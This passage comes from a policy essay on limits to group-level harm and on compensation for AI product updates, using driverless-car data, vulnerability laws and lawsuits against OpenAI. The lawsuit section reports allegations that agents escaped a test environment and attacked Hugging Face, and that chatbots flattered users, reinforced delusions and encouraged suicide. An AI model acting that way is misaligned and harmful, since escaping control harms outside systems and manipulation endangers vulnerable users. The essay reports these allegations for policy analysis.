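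Requiring compensation would allow every release in the table but make some of them unprofitable. Paying 50 people 10,000 units each costs 500,000 units, half of what users gain. A company that earned less than half of the value it created would lose money on the update, so it would have a good reason to fix it first. But if only one victim in ten received a payment, the cost would fall to 50,000 units, and the company would profit if it earned more than 5% of the value.

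### What a company would have to measure

A company can define groups without knowing each user's diagnosis. In simulated conversations, it can script the vulnerable users. In real use, it can count warning signs for each version of the AI and keep only the totals. For traits that conversations don't reveal, volunteers could answer health questions for outside researchers, who would tell the company only how each group fared. These methods would still miss some people.

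The company also needs a baseline. The previous version is the most convenient because an A/B test compares the two directly. But if the previous version was dangerous, a new one can match it and still be dangerous. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, the version it restored was also flattering. Comparing the chatbot with no chatbot would be more informative, but it requires a separate study.

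Harm is hard to count, so the company may have to count bad replies instead. Bad replies are reason enough to block a release, but a low count doesn't prove that a version is safe, just as suppressing irregular heartbeats didn't prove that the heart drugs were safe.

The company should decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise, people who want to launch can keep finding reasons to wait for another week of data. Suppose 2% of vulnerable users suffer serious harm in a month with the old version. The company gives the new version to 1,000 vulnerable users for a month and commits to stopping if 30 or more of them suffer serious harm, when 20 would be normal. A version with the same risk as the old one would trigger the rule about 2% of the time, while a version that doubled the risk would trigger it about 96% of the time.

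Someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should apply the rule. Drug trials use monitoring boards for this, but a board that can only advise might not be enough. The Zurich researchers didn't follow their ethics committee's advice, and OpenAI released its flattering update despite its testers' doubts. An outside board with the power to halt a rollout would slow some releases, so it makes more sense for major changes to a chatbot's personality or memory than for every small repair.

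### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best precedent for group limits. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) advised the European Commission that these cars should not put any category of road user, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and passengers, at more risk than human drivers do. A company couldn't offset extra injuries with other benefits, such as cleaner air or less congestion, and a fall in average harm wouldn't be enough. Every new model or update would have to meet the standard separately.

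This recommendation is close to the rule that no group may be worse off, with human driving as the baseline. The independent experts who made it also wanted driverless cars to reduce existing inequalities. For example, if cyclists suffered a larger share of deaths than their share of time on the road, regulators could require the cars to take extra care around them. The experts' recommendations were not law.

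Bonnefon and colleagues warned that conclusive injury statistics might take decades, because serious crashes were rare and there were few driverless cars. Six years later, there is already enough data for some useful comparisons. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares how many crashes it has had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

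| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 1,023 | About 182 | 82% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Pedestrians and cyclists gained more than the average suggests. They are among the people most easily hurt on the road, and most are bystanders who never agreed to share it with driverless cars. On these figures, Waymo easily meets the expert group's standard for them. If the expected figure of 93 pedestrian crashes is about right, chance alone is very unlikely to explain why there were only seven.

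Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crashes that it must report to the US road safety regulator. It also publishes the data so others can check them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and reached a similar overall conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways and snow.

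Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo also classifies crashes by type and by the worst injury in each, so the published table can't separate injuries to Waymo's passengers from injuries to people in other cars.

Some pedestrians could still face a problem even if the result for pedestrians overall is good. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry on November 9 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix.

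The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The regulator is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in California. None of this shows that Waymo endangers children more than human drivers do, since people also pass stopped school buses. But the 93% figure can't be used to rule out a higher risk to children, because it combines pedestrians of all ages.

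The inquiry is also a good example of independent enforcement, because an outside body is checking whether a repair worked for a particular group without having to wait for a child to die. Chatbots are much harder to supervise this way. A car's sensors record a pedestrian whether or not the pedestrian complains, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers. Chatbots have no comparable baseline, because nobody keeps records of how often friends or strangers talk people into delusions.

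### Objections to group limits

The most serious objection is that protecting a small group could deny everyone else a large benefit. Suppose an update would prevent 200 breakdowns among ordinary users and cause 50 among the 1,000. A strict ceiling would block it, as would either rule that compares a group's position before and after the release, and 150 more people would have breakdowns than if it were released.

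The company could usually avoid this dilemma by leaving the 1,000 on the old version. If it can't separate them from everyone else, the rules should allow an exception when a release prevents harm as grave as the harm it causes. The company would have to show that it had looked for a safer alternative. The exception wouldn't cover an update that only saves people time, and most updates are probably more like that. Strict limits can still greatly reduce the total benefit, especially in the skewed cases where the price of fairness was highest.

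Another objection is that groups can be divided down to a single person, and nearly every update makes somebody worse off. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a company checked a harmless update on 200 groups and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it should expect the update to appear to hurt about ten of them.

The usual approach is to name a few groups before the test, choosing those that earlier evidence or common sense suggests are at higher risk, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis. Researchers can then require stronger evidence before treating a surprising result in any other group as real. They shouldn't ignore such a result, but they can investigate it before blocking the release.

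Companies could also get around the limit in the opposite way, by making groups too large. If a company combined the 1,000 people prone to delusions with 99,000 users who were in no danger, the group's average risk would be 1 in 2,000. The update would then satisfy a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, even though nobody was any safer. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company choose the groups.

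Finally, a company might avoid measuring harm so that it never discovers a breach. Regulators can remove this incentive by treating missing evidence as a failed test, as they do with drugs. For example, a company that hadn't tested a new personality on simulated teenagers could release it only to adults. This rule is harder to enforce for problems nobody has thought of, so the company would still need to watch for them after release and publish what it found.

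### Laws that protect vulnerable users

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system seriously distorts a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

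The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion, so it could cover a chatbot trained on approval that learns to manipulate vulnerable users without anyone planning it. But the ban is much narrower than a general limit on group risk. A regulator would have to show that the system exploited a vulnerability, and an update that handles psychosis worse than the old version might not qualify. The law's examples of a social or economic situation include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so someone who is lonely after a divorce would probably have a weak case.

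California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may well include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default show a reminder at least every three hours that the user should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

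People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a company can follow the required procedure and still release a version more dangerous than the last. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number is a poor measure of safety because a chatbot that gets better at recognizing suicidal users will make more referrals.

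### What the states allege

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, helped with suicide and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

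If the states win on the main allegation, OpenAI might have to pay penalties and change its practices. But a company could respond to a case about misleading claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer for children.

California's suit against OpenAI, reported on November 16 in Barmann's (2026) *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, mostly concerns bystanders. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, from which hundreds of agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

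California argues that people who rely on computers connected to the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". The state is trying to move the cost of learning back to the company that learns from them. But civil penalties generally go to the government, so even if California wins, the people whose systems the agents damaged might not be compensated.

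Courts have not yet decided whether the allegations in these nine suits are true. The suits are only weeks old, whereas some of the private cases began in 2025.

### What injured users and their families allege

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped twelve private cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle them, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' description of eight of them. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, including two minors.

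The plaintiffs mostly rely on old legal ideas. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's family argues ChatGPT was a defective product because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. A court that accepted this argument wouldn't need to find OpenAI careless, but it would still have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

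A company might learn that somebody is vulnerable from what they tell its chatbot. In a separate suit, Michael Lines, a user with bipolar disorder, alleges that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*). He says that during a manic episode in 2025, the chatbot encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and didn't refer him to a doctor or crisis line when he asked for help. He attempted suicide and survived. He wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

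If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI would have needed no detector or extra medical data to identify Lines as vulnerable, since he had volunteered the information. The company could hardly argue that finding out would have been too expensive. The suit also cites OpenAI's own research on loneliness as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Using the research this way is fair to the plaintiff, but it may lead other companies to conclude that studying harm is legally risky. Courts and lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating a failure to investigate an obvious danger at least as severely as knowing about it.

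In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide and, according to his lawyers, had no history of mental health problems. If that is right, a limit that protected only people with known psychiatric conditions would not have covered him, but a limit that protected all minors would have. In the other two suits, the plaintiffs claim that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. The lawyers expect all three cases to join the San Francisco group.

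Bystanders have also gone to court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only whether the case had to wait for similar ones in state court and did not rule on OpenAI's responsibility. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If courts accept that defense broadly, it will be much harder for bystanders to recover damages.

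Some families may receive money without a trial. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed in principle to settle cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including the suit Megan Garcia filed after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. A private settlement can help a grieving family, but the public can still learn very little from it about what went wrong.

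Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, and judges can order them to change a product. But lawsuits are a poor way to compensate everyone who was harmed. Someone recovering from psychosis may be unable to face years of litigation, and someone who still believes the delusion won't sue. If ten of the 50 people harmed in the example sued and half of them won full damages, the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm.

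### Paying people without a trial

Bonnefon and colleagues recommended fair compensation for people hurt by driverless cars, which they suggested might include no-fault schemes that pay victims without establishing who was to blame. The United States has had such a scheme for common vaccines since 1988. An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a person's injury fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is good evidence of another cause. People with other injuries can still claim, but they must prove that the vaccine caused them.

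A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents funds compensation for rare injuries, so everyone who gets vaccinated shares the cost. A chatbot fund could work the same way. If each unit in the example were worth $20, a breakdown would cost $200,000 and the update would cause about $10 million in harm. A charge of $10 per user would cover that and leave ordinary users with half of their $20 benefit.

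Proving what caused an injury would be harder than it is for vaccines. A vaccination happens on a particular date, whereas a person may talk to a chatbot every day for a year while also losing a job and sleeping badly. But chat logs would give claimants a kind of evidence that vaccine claims lack. A fund could presume that the chatbot caused the injury if, for example, a log showed that it had told someone to stop taking an antipsychotic and the person went to the hospital within a month. Claimants would have to share very private conversations, so the fund would need strict rules about who could read them.

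No-fault payments can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The vaccine tax is the same however many injuries a product causes, and people usually have to go through the program before they can sue a manufacturer. Limiting lawsuits this way is easier to justify for vaccines, which regulators approve after large trials, than for a chatbot update that only the company has approved. A chatbot fund should probably charge companies more if their products cause more injuries, as insurance for workplace accidents often does, and leave victims free to sue over serious misconduct.

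For COVID-19 vaccines, the United States used a different compensation program, which gives people only a year to file a claim and pays nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims related to COVID-19 and paid fewer than a hundred. A similar fund for chatbots would protect companies from lawsuits but leave most of the cost with the people they had harmed.

Research injuries are a closer comparison, because the injured person took a risk partly so that others could learn. US rules don't require researchers to pay for such injuries. For studies with more than minimal risk, researchers only have to tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available. The CIOMS guidelines, however, call for free treatment and compensation regardless of fault.

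Germany requires sponsors of drug trials to buy insurance that pays even if nobody else is liable. An AI company could buy similar cover before an A/B test or a staged rollout. Before setting a price, an insurer that might have to pay for 50 breakdowns would want to know how the new version affects people prone to delusions, so the company would have a financial reason to find out.
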